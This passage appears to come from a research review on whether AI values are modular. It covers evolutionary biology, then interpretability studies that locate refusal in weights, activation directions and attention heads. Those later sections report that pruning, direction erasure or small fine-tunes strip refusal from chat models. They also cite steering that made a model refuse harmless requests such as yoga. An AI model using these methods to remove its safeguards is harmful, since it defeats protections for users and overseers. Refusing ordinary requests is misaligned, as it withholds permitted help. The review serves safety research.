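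However, neither arrow had a preferred direction on its own, so the two could be at right angles even when each gene affected both traits. Random environmental change therefore favoured the ability to move in any direction, but it didn't favour having a separate gene for each trait. Draghi and Wagner found that a modular pattern can evolve when the environment changes in a non-random way, as one would expect from Altenberg's condition.

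### Separate traits without separate parts

The toy model can achieve this without modules if we reverse one sign, so that C = b − ca. When c = 1, V = a + b and C = b − a, so both parameters affect both traits fully. Raising a and b by ½ each raises V by 1 and leaves C unchanged, because the two side effects cancel. The step's length is 0.71, shorter than in the modular system. Training on C lowers a by as much as it raises b, so V doesn't change.

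Biologists call this arrangement hidden pleiotropy, and it is central to an objection Thomas Hansen raised in 2003. If each gene affects only one trait, fewer genes can change each trait. Below a certain level of pleiotropy, the loss of variation outweighs the gain in independence. Hansen first considered genes whose side effects always push two traits the same way and so can't cancel. Even in that case, the most adaptable design wasn't fully modular, and about 16% of its genetic variation affected both traits.

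In *Genotype-Phenotype Maps Maximizing Evolvability*, Pavlicev and Hansen (2011) extended the analysis to side effects that can cancel each other. They measured how much genetic variation is available for a change in one direction while selection holds everything else in place. In the toy model, this measure is 1 divided by the square of the step length. With the original signs, it falls from 1 at c = 0 to about 0.02 at c = 0.9.

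Suppose ten equally variable genes affect two traits. In a modular design, each trait has its own five genes. With hidden pleiotropy, all ten genes affect both traits, which doubles the available variation if a gene's effect on one trait doesn't shrink when it also affects the other. If each gene instead has a fixed total effect to divide between the traits, the two designs provide the same amount of variation.

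In a real population, selection removes harmful variants, and the result then depends on how common and how large the mutations are. If they are common and small, hidden pleiotropy usually does better. Its advantage is about 41% when selection holds both traits in place equally strongly. Averaged over all directions of change, the modular design does better only if selection on one trait is roughly 14 times as strong as on the other. If mutations are rare and large, the two designs do equally well when selection is equally strong on both traits, and the modular design does better in every other case. This is because there is little other variation to offset the damage from a large mutation's side effects.

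In *Effects of Genetic Architecture on Evolution of Multiple Traits*, Just and Zhu also report experiments in which pleiotropy (one gene affecting several traits) made simulated evolution more effective, even though each trait contributed separately to fitness.

Training a neural network changes many parameters slightly at each step, which is closer to the case of common, small mutations, although training doesn't depend on a supply of random variants. The comparison suggests that a developer could change a value or a capability without changing the other, even if the two share most of their parameters, as long as the developer could find the right combination of changes and didn't look only for a separate region.

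Hidden pleiotropy also has a weakness, because the cancellation depends on a balance between genes. Pavlicev and Hansen point out that evolution can upset this balance as some gene variants become more common, whereas a modular design has no side effects to balance. They suggest that modularity may therefore have a greater long-term advantage for traits that always face separate selection. In the toy model, coupling also returns if later changes weaken only one of the two cross-effects.

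### Testing the benefit in simulations

A simulation can easily seem to demonstrate the benefits of modularity when it doesn't. In *On the Origin of Modular Variation*, Lipson, Pollack and Suh (2002) reported that modularity arises spontaneously when the environment changes and increases with the rate of change. Their simulated organisms were eight-by-eight tables of the numbers −1, 0 and 1. Each table turned eight environmental conditions into eight traits. The more zeros a table contained, the more modular it counted as. When conditions changed quickly, zeros made up more than the one third expected by chance. Their explanation was that separate traits can adapt separately.

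Gardner and Zuidema (2003), in *Is Evolvability Involved in the Origin of Modular Variation?*, found a simpler explanation, which is that zeros were immediately advantageous in themselves. The conditions and the target traits were always −1 or 1, while the traits a table produced could be anywhere from −8 to 8. A row with many zeros adds up fewer numbers, so its trait stays close to zero and therefore close to any possible target. On average, a random row with no zeros misses its target by about 2.5, whereas a row with seven zeros misses by only 1.

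To test this, Gardner and Zuidema ran the simulation with mutation switched off. Existing tables could then become more or less common, but none could adapt, so selection could not favour adaptability. Zeros still rose to between 34.9% and 35.9% of the entries, depending on how fast the environment changed. The increase was small, but it appeared at every rate of change they tried.

They also noticed that each trait depended on its own row of the table. Changing one row never affected another trait, so selection could already improve each trait separately, and modularity had no interference to remove. The same is true of the 2009 matrix model of Kashtan and colleagues, so the speed-up in that model isn't evidence for Wagner and Altenberg's argument.

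Gardner and Zuidema allowed that modularity might still make an organism more robust to changes in its conditions, which is a different benefit from making the organism easier to change. If each condition affects only one trait, a change in that condition disturbs only that trait.

### Learning without forgetting

A better test of interference is whether a network keeps its old skills when it learns new ones. Neural networks often lose the old skills rapidly, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* attributes this partly to the way information for a task tends to be spread over many nodes and links. In the toy model, forgetting corresponds to V moving when training raises C.

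Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, simulated animals that had to learn which foods were safe. Each animal lived for three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Summer and winter each had four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the animal met all four every day. The poisonous foods were chosen at random for each lifetime and stayed the same from year to year, so an animal that remembered last summer's foods could avoid the poisonous ones without tasting them again.

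Evolution set the wiring of each animal's network over 20,000 generations, and the network then learned during the animal's life. In half the runs, selection depended only on performance. In the other half, it also favoured networks with fewer links, as in Clune and colleagues' earlier experiments.

The networks with a connection cost had a median score of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for those without one. A perfect score was 1, and an animal that ate everything or nothing would score 0.5. In a separate test, Ellefsen and colleagues trained the best networks on winter foods for 50 days and then switched them to summer foods. The networks evolved with a connection cost kept more of what they had learned about the winter foods and learned the summer foods better.

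To check that memory explained the difference, the same group ran the evolution again, but at the end of each season erased everything the animals had learned. Both kinds of network now scored 0.91. The networks without a connection cost did better than before, probably because what they had learned in one season had interfered with the next. Those with a connection cost did slightly worse than before, since they could no longer use what they had learned in earlier seasons.

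It is less clear that modularity was responsible. The networks with a connection cost also had far fewer links (a median of 35.5, compared with 82), which might reduce forgetting on its own. Ellefsen and colleagues say they can't rule this out. There was some more direct evidence for modularity. In 31% of the runs with the cost, and 4% of those without it, the inputs for reward and punishment were in a separate module from the inputs for food. Across both groups, networks with this separation had a median score of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the rest. But this separation is between learning and skills, rather than between different skills. Networks evolved with the cost but without this separation had a median modularity (Q) of 0.25, only slightly above the 0.20 for networks evolved without the cost.

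The benefit also depended on the networks' ability to control where learning took place. They could include neurons that turned learning up or down at particular links. When Ellefsen and colleagues removed this ability, the scores fell to 0.72 with the connection cost and 0.70 without it. Modular wiring did little to help networks that couldn't restrict learning to the relevant links. Gradient descent partly substitutes for this control, because it doesn't change a parameter if changing it wouldn't affect the error. Training on C therefore never changes a in the toy model when c = 0.

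The task also made separation unusually easy. Each season's foods had their own four inputs, which were inactive in the other season, so the problem was partly divided before evolution began. Ellefsen and colleagues suggest testing whether the result holds when several skills share the same inputs. A language model is much closer to that case, since it receives every task as text and passes it through the same residual stream. Any separation between its skills, or between its skills and its values, would have to develop during training.

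## Whether training gives language models a modular structure

Unlike evolution, gradient descent adjusts a single network, without a population of competing networks or random mutations. Some of the pressures that make evolved networks modular have rough counterparts in training, but each analogy fails in some respect.

### Pressures in evolution and in training

Language models train on mixed data. One batch may contain a recipe, some Python code and a court ruling, and each update reduces the average error over all of them. This resembles the matrix model when its goals alternate very quickly, which amounts to optimising their average. A "goal" in that model is one input with its desired output, which machine-learning researchers would call a training example. Kashtan and colleagues also changed each entry of the matrix according to the slope of the fitness function, much as gradient descent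 uses the slope of the error.

A parallel to the logic circuits is harder to find in language model training. The same four inputs could require an output of 1 under one goal and 0 under the other, so no fixed circuit could satisfy both goals and the population had to keep rewiring. The text given to a language model usually shows which task is wanted, so one fixed set of weights can handle every task and being easy to rewire brings no benefit.

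In the matrix model, averaging produces modules only because a matrix must be modular to fit both examples. A language model has billions of weights, and many different settings of them probably predict text about equally well, so training on mixed data may not produce a modular one.

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This is roughly the same as penalising the sum of the squared weights, which favours the tangled solution in the matrix model when there is a single goal. An L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, would favour neither solution in the two-by-two case, since ½ + ½ equals 1 + 0. Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions with either kind of penalty, which suggests that the combination of goals matters more than the exact penalty.

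Ordinary language-model training includes no connection cost like the one Clune and colleagues used. The closest counterparts are methods that remove links altogether, such as pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes networks that learned simple navigation tasks by trial and error. As the experimenters raised a connection cost, the networks split into one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement, but performance collapsed when the cost rose well beyond that point.

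Training on one task at a time can also produce modules, but only if the network has added components. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, 2024) describes simple networks that were trained on tasks in blocks and developed separate groups of weights for them. Extra gates switched these groups on and off. The gates' values changed faster than the weights, could not be negative and had an upper limit. Standard transformers don't have gates of this kind.

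### Clusters and masks in small networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights of image classifiers. They treated the size of each weight as the strength of a link, divided each network into 12 clusters and calculated a score called the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the link strengths at each neuron in the cluster. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's connections that lead outside it. Twelve isolated clusters would score 0, and a random division into equal clusters would score about 11. Fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

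Training lowered the score in most conditions. But a few large weights alone can make a network look clustered, so the experimenters shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the shuffled copies with the original. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Pruning lowered the score of the fully connected networks, as the connection-cost theory predicts, but it did not make small convolutional networks more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies.

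The results for weight decay were less clear. In the fully connected networks, weight decay lowered the score before pruning but made the networks less clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. In the small convolutional networks, it improved both measures before pruning. Training on a simple mixture of two data sets also gave ambiguous results, but a task with separable parts worked better. Networks that had to add the classes of two unrelated images were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks whose two images always belonged to the same class.

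*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more modular than all 320 of its shuffled copies, but this was true of only one in ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Finding clusters in a network's weights doesn't show what those clusters do. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead started with a function and searched for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network, gave every weight a switch, and trained only the switches to do well on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights still on at the end form the module for that subtask. Inverting the switches shows what the network can do without that module.

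One network learned to add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output neurons for both operations. Its hidden layers used largely different weights for addition and multiplication, while the input and output layers shared more. Another network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. It learned addition separately for each sum instead of reusing one set of weights. When the experimenters removed the weights for the first sum, accuracy on the second was still 94% in a simple feedforward network and about 100% in a recurrent one.

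Values are supposed to shape choices across many situations, but a network might learn "be careful" separately for medical questions, code and chemistry. Each copy could be a separate module, and a developer who corrected one would leave the others unchanged.

### Specialisation in recent language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent measurement in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task used pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by how strongly the answer depended on that neuron.

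For each task, the researchers took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. Two tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of the neurons in their combined sets, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the sets are the same size, about 23% of one task's neurons also appear in the other's set when the tasks are in the same domain, and about 6% when they are in different domains.

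The group then disrupted each task's top neurons by replacing their activations with those from the other prompt in the pair, and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
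| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is good evidence of functional modularity because it tests the effect of altering one part. But the modules aren't separate regions, since neurons for all four domains lie side by side in the middle and later layers. The separation is also weaker for social reasoning, the domain closest to values. That domain includes tasks about moral and social norms, but they test whether a model can recognise a norm, not whether it follows one.

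The scoring method probably makes the domains look more separate than they are. A neuron that responds equally to both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model can't do the task without it. The comparison therefore leaves out neurons that many tasks need in the same way.

Some of the overlap between the neurons that related tasks use may not come from training. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and applied a similar method at every step. Two closely related grammar tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons before training began, compared with a baseline of about 4%. By around step 80, the overlap had risen to 53–61%. The physical-reasoning tasks, which the model was not yet learning, stayed near their baseline almost throughout. Training therefore seems to strengthen the overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show that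 training created it.

Han and colleagues partly answer this by running their tests on GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but none among the three kinds of reasoning.

Modules may form because they reduce interference. If two computations on the same text use overlapping codes, they can corrupt each other, and if they share neurons, learning one can damage the other. Only the first problem raises the error immediately, so it is the more likely cause. Avoiding the second helps later learning, much as evolvability helps later adaptation, but gradient descent trains a single network and so can't select the better learner from a population. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet. The results do suggest that a network can specialise without the energy limits of a brain, since the training objective doesn't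 penalise active neurons.

How many modules a model has depends partly on how many the researcher looks for. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a three-billion-parameter model into 10, 15 or 20 groups. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared every time, but a single programming module in the 10-group division became several narrower ones in the 20-group division.

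A few parts can also have a large effect on a concept without being devoted to it. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) looked for the attention heads whose output points most closely in a given concept's direction. Between 3 and 10 heads were enough for each concept they tried. In a small model with 208 heads, reversing the output of five cut the share of French questions answered in French from 85% to under 2%. But reversing the heads for "San Francisco" led the model to list New York and London among the cities of California. For the concepts they compared, the heads were in the same places before and after the model was trained as an assistant.

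Finding where a model performs a function doesn't show where it could learn a new one. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025), fine-tuning the modules associated with a skill worked about as well as fine-tuning modules chosen at random. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, similarly found that adaptation worked when they restricted it to any single group of weight matrices. This flexibility is a problem for Ngo's proposal to delete a harmful region and retrain what is left. Retraining might recover the useful abilities, but it could also rebuild the harmful ability elsewhere.

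### Superposition

A model can represent more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe superposition as a main reason single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

A network can store three features in two neurons, but this works well only if the features rarely occur together. For example, it can give feature A the direction (1, 0), B the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and C the direction (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. If only A is active, the reading along A is 1 and the readings along B and C are −0.5, which the network can ignore by discarding negative values. If A and B are both active, the readings along A and B are only 0.5. If all three are equally active, they cancel out.

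Now suppose a developer wants to remove B. Deleting the second neuron reduces B's reading to 0.25, but it does the same to C and makes the two indistinguishable. Erasing the direction of B from the activations works better, because it removes B entirely and leaves A and C at 0.75. The side effects are much smaller with more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, erasing one random direction typically lowers the reading along another by about 0.02%. Real features aren't random, though, and related ones may overlap far more.

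A feature can therefore be nearly separate as a direction even though it shares the weights that produce it with other features. Each neuron contributes to many features, so each weight attached to it does too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. To erase a direction permanently, a developer would have to adjust every matrix that writes it into the residual stream. A search for clusters in the weights could easily miss such a feature, even if the feature were easy to control while the model runs.

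### Mixture-of-experts models

Some language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, instead of a single larger block. A router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, for example 8 out of 128. The main purpose is to save computation, since most of the model's parameters are unused for any one token.

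*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether each expert in two models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, handles a single subject, such as medicine or law. For each expert, it identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert in a single subject should draw on one cluster, while 20 random features would cover about 16.6. The experts averaged around 11. This count may exaggerate how mixed the experts are, since one subject could span several of these narrow clusters, but they are still far from handling one subject each.

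Training may discourage specialisation by subject. Developers usually penalise a model for sending too many tokens to a few experts, because the others would then learn little. If a batch contains only a few documents, balancing the load means spreading each document's tokens across many experts. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that unrelated features can share an expert more safely than related ones because they are rarely active together, which is the same reasoning used to explain superposition.

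Herbst and colleagues found more order when they compared twelve models on 58 concepts. A single neuron inside an expert could usually identify a concept better than a single neuron in an ordinary model. They describe experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), however, argues that routing follows the geometry of a model's activations, and that this geometry need not match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective to make it match.

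Much of this disagreement comes from treating the expert as the natural unit of analysis. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at neurons instead. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most on text from one domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. The neurons selected for only one domain were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts were also used for other domains. So the models contain groups of neurons that specialise by subject, but these groups don't match the division into experts.

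A more practical test is to remove most of a model's experts and measure how well it still performs. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as mathematics or biology. With a quarter of its experts, a standard model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy on that subject's questions, and with an eighth it lost about 15. Its experts tended to specialize in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, which occur in text on every subject.

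The same team then trained a model, EMO, in which all the tokens in a document had to use experts from the same limited pool, although different documents could use different pools. The team also balanced the load on experts over many more documents at once, so that the balancing didn't conflict with the shared pools. EMO lost only about 1 point when run with a quarter of its experts and 3 with an eighth. Its groups of experts corresponded to subjects, although the documents had no subject labels. With all its experts, EMO performed almost as well as the standard model overall, but somewhat worse at grade-school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%).

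The two models had the same architecture and training data, so the difference came from the training method. Having separate parts was not enough to make those parts separately usable. But EMO's pools depend on documents having subjects, and a value such as honesty should matter in documents of every kind, so there is little reason to expect this method to collect honesty in one group of experts.

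### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to remove most of the links. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This is much closer to Clune and colleagues' connection cost than weight decay is, but it sets a fixed limit on the number of links, whereas evolution could keep an extra link if it was useful enough.

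The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quote mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing the activation of everything outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many links as those in ordinary models with the same overall error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

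The quote-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 links. One neuron in the first layer detects quote marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit's main components have 41 links to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses, so it is fairly well separated but not isolated.

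A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 links to the rest of the network, and even in these very sparse models, some concepts are spread across several parts that also have other functions.

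*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models had an interpretable role, which was not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

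They also tried using a sparse model to control an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match an existing ordinary model, along with layers that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They propose training sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours such as deception or refusal, but they demonstrated the method only with quote marks and colons.

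## Whether a model's values sit in a separable part

If a value sits in a separable part of a model, at least three things should be true: changing the part should change the behaviour, the part should do nothing else, and different methods of looking for it should find the same part. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) call these properties reliability, locality and convergent identifiability in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*. They define a safety region as a subset of parameters, neurons or layers that supposedly carries a model's safety behaviour, and argue that it needs all three properties.

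Reliability proves little by itself, because disabling part of a model can stop a behavior that isn't stored there. A model with enough damage, for example, will stop refusing harmful requests because it has stopped doing anything useful. Locality rules out this kind of false positive by requiring that the model's other abilities stay intact. Convergent identifiability matters because a region that moves whenever researchers change their test questions may reflect the questions more than the model.

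Most of the evidence concerns refusal, and "safety" in this literature usually means little more than declining harmful requests.

### A small share of the weights

Refusal seemed to depend on few parameters in two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, that Wei, Huang and colleagues studied in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They scored every weight separately for its importance to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. With those weights removed, the smaller model went from refusing every harmful request in the test to complying with more than 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

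This supports reliability, but the support for locality is weaker than it looks. Guessing would score roughly 37% on those six tests, so a fall from 58% to 50% would remove more than a third of the model's lead over guessing. The separation also depended on first setting aside the weights that ordinary tasks need. When the researchers skipped that step and removed the weights with the highest scores for refusal, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Many of the weights that matter most for refusal therefore also matter for ordinary tasks. This makes sense, because to refuse to help with a fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise it as fraud and write a grammatical reply.

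Wei and colleagues also looked for attention heads whose activity distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. More than half of the heads did so with over 95% accuracy. But removing the most accurate heads isolated refusal less effectively than removing the selected weights. Much of the network carries information about harm, but a part that carries this information does not necessarily use it to produce refusals.

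The most important test for drift was to freeze the safety-critical weights and then train the model on something else. If those weights hold the safe behaviour, freezing them should preserve it. With no weights frozen, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 examples from a general instruction data set. Freezing the most safety-relevant 48% of all weights left that figure at 94%, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. Freezing helped much more when there were only 10 training examples, with 67% of the weights frozen reducing compliance from 53% to 23%.

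Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. If so, a behaviour can depend on one part of a model and still change while that part is frozen. But Li and colleagues point out that two later groups, which defined their regions by neurons and by layers, reported that freezing did preserve safety.

### One direction or several

A second finding from 2024 concerned activations instead of weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each had a direction that separated its average activations on harmful instructions from those on harmless ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing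 the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

The side effects were small, with scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changing by no more than 1.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. This is much stronger evidence for locality than the 3% of weights. The two results are compatible because superposition lets a feature have a nearly separate direction even when it shares its weights with many other features.

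But something else in the model also supported refusal when the developer's default instructions came first. With the single direction erased, the largest Llama 2 model complied with 63% of harmful requests in one test without those instructions, but with only 4% when they were included.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used gradient descent to search for more directions that control refusal and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A two-dimensional cone is like the set of compass bearings from north to east. If every bearing in that set controls refusal, calling any one of them the refusal direction is arbitrary.

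A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that responds to many inputs. Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected when another is erased. They found several, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

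*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of dangerous requests, questions with missing information, tasks the model can't perform and questions that treat it as a person. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma 2, the model examined most closely, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, which means they were about 53° to 66° apart.

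Yet pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, until they refused almost everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused. Some directions led to moral objections, others to expressions of confusion or reminders that the model has no body.

Erasing directions gave a different result. In Gemma 2, erasing a direction estimated from any one of the 11 kinds of refusal stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a shared test set, while erasing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 stopped 81%. A direction estimated from one kind probably combines a component common to all kinds with details specific to that one, and mixing the kinds makes the common component stand out.

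Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine what the directions consist of. These are separate networks that break a model's activations into a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Several features were active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to particular styles or subjects. Refusal therefore seems to have a shared core but not to be a single, uniform part of the model.

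Refusal may also have backups. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. An experimenter who looks only at active features would miss these.

Attention heads also show concentrated influence. Su and colleagues traced concepts including safety to a few heads. Weakening the output of these heads, which hold about 0.1% of the model's weights, made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. This is more evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that the heads do nothing else or that another method would identify them.

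### Ten searches for the same region

Li and colleagues tested convergent identifiability. They ran each of four published methods for finding safety regions repeatedly on the same model, changing only the set of harmful questions used for the search. If the region depends on the model and not on the questions, each method should find about the same region every time.

The methods select parts of very different sizes. Wei and colleagues' method selects individual weights and has two versions, SNIP and Wanda, which score importance differently. SafeNeuron selects rows or columns of the weight matrices. NLSR selects weights in small matrices that fine-tuning adds to an otherwise unchanged model. SafeLayer selects a run of neighbouring layers.

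To compare the regions, Li and colleagues used intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (number of parts in every region) / (number of parts in at least one region)

The IoU ranges from 0 for regions with nothing in common to 1 for identical regions. For example, two regions of 100 weights each that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or about 0.33. Li and colleagues calculated the IoU across ten data sets at once, then recalculated it after removing the parts that the same method had identified as important for ordinary requests.

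| Method | Parts selected | IoU across ten data sets | IoU without parts used for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights added in fine-tuning | 0.39–0.45 in two models, 0.01 in a third | 0.08–0.09 in two models, 0.001 in the third |

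The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and fell to between about 0.08 and 0.37 once the parts used for ordinary requests were removed. The parts that all ten searches found were disproportionately ones also needed for ordinary requests. The remaining parts, which should be the ones devoted to safety, depended heavily on the questions.

SafeLayer had mixed results. Its first stage looks for the layers where a model's activations begin to differ between harmful and harmless requests, and it found them in about the same place for all ten data sets. The second stage tries to find the exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a range of layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published counts, and different question sets gave different boundaries.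 In Llama 2, the upper boundary could have been layer 16, 20, 24 or 29.

These low scores are weaker evidence against a safety region than they appear, because the IoU across ten regions can be low even when the regions share most of their weights. Suppose each of ten regions contains 100 weights, of which 70 are common to all ten and 30 are unique to that region. The union contains 70 + 300 = 370 weights, so the IoU is only 70/370, or about 0.19.

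The same arithmetic applies to the real scores. When SNIP selected the top 1% of weights in the smaller Llama 2 model, the IoU was 0.29. Between 31% and 80% of each region could have been common to all ten, depending on how the remaining weights were distributed. Random selections of 1% would have shared almost no weights, so the overlap was clearly not due to chance.

However, the overlap may not be specific to safety. Wanda's score multiplies a weight's size by the strength of the signal that reaches it, and a weight's size doesn't depend on the questions. Large weights will therefore tend to score high on any data set, which probably helps explain why Wanda had the highest overlap. For SNIP's top 1%, removing the weights most important for ordinary requests reduced the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. That is still far above chance, but the set of shared weights is smaller and less certain.

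The searches also disagreed more when their data sets were less alike. Nine of the ten data sets came from one source, and the tenth was the set each method had originally used. When Li and colleagues tested SafeNeuron on a Llama 3 model, adding the last of the nine similar sets reduced the overlap by only 3%. Adding the original set last reduced it by 24%, so the region was less stable than the similar sets had suggested.

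They then gave each search questions about a single kind of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two sets of questions were in meaning, the more the regions found for them overlapped (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). With SafeNeuron the relationship was weak (0.12 to 0.28). The stronger result may arise because a model learns partly separate ways of refusing different kinds of request, much as the small network of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice. Or the searches may have picked up weights for understanding each subject, which would also differ between drugs and cybercrime.

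*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports more agreement, in models that accept both images and text. Within one language, the neurons identified for different kinds of input overlapped by about 70–80%, and the overlap between languages was moderate. Neurons identified in Chinese or German also helped make the models safer in other languages. Some of these neurons therefore seem to work across languages and kinds of input, although the overlaps don't measure how many of them ordinary tasks also use.

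### Safety and ordinary learning

A safety region might also show up in how training changes a model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared each model before and after alignment training and identified the directions in which its weights had changed most. Some proposed defences treat these as safety directions and try to protect them during later training.

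Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the supposed safety directions. If those directions are specific to safety, this should preserve much of the change from training on harmful answers and little of the change from training on mathematics.

Instead, it preserved both. When the top quarter of the directions was kept in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, compared with 50% for a random quarter. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.55 to 1.80, compared with about 1.65 for a random quarter. Any training appears to have a large effect along these directions.

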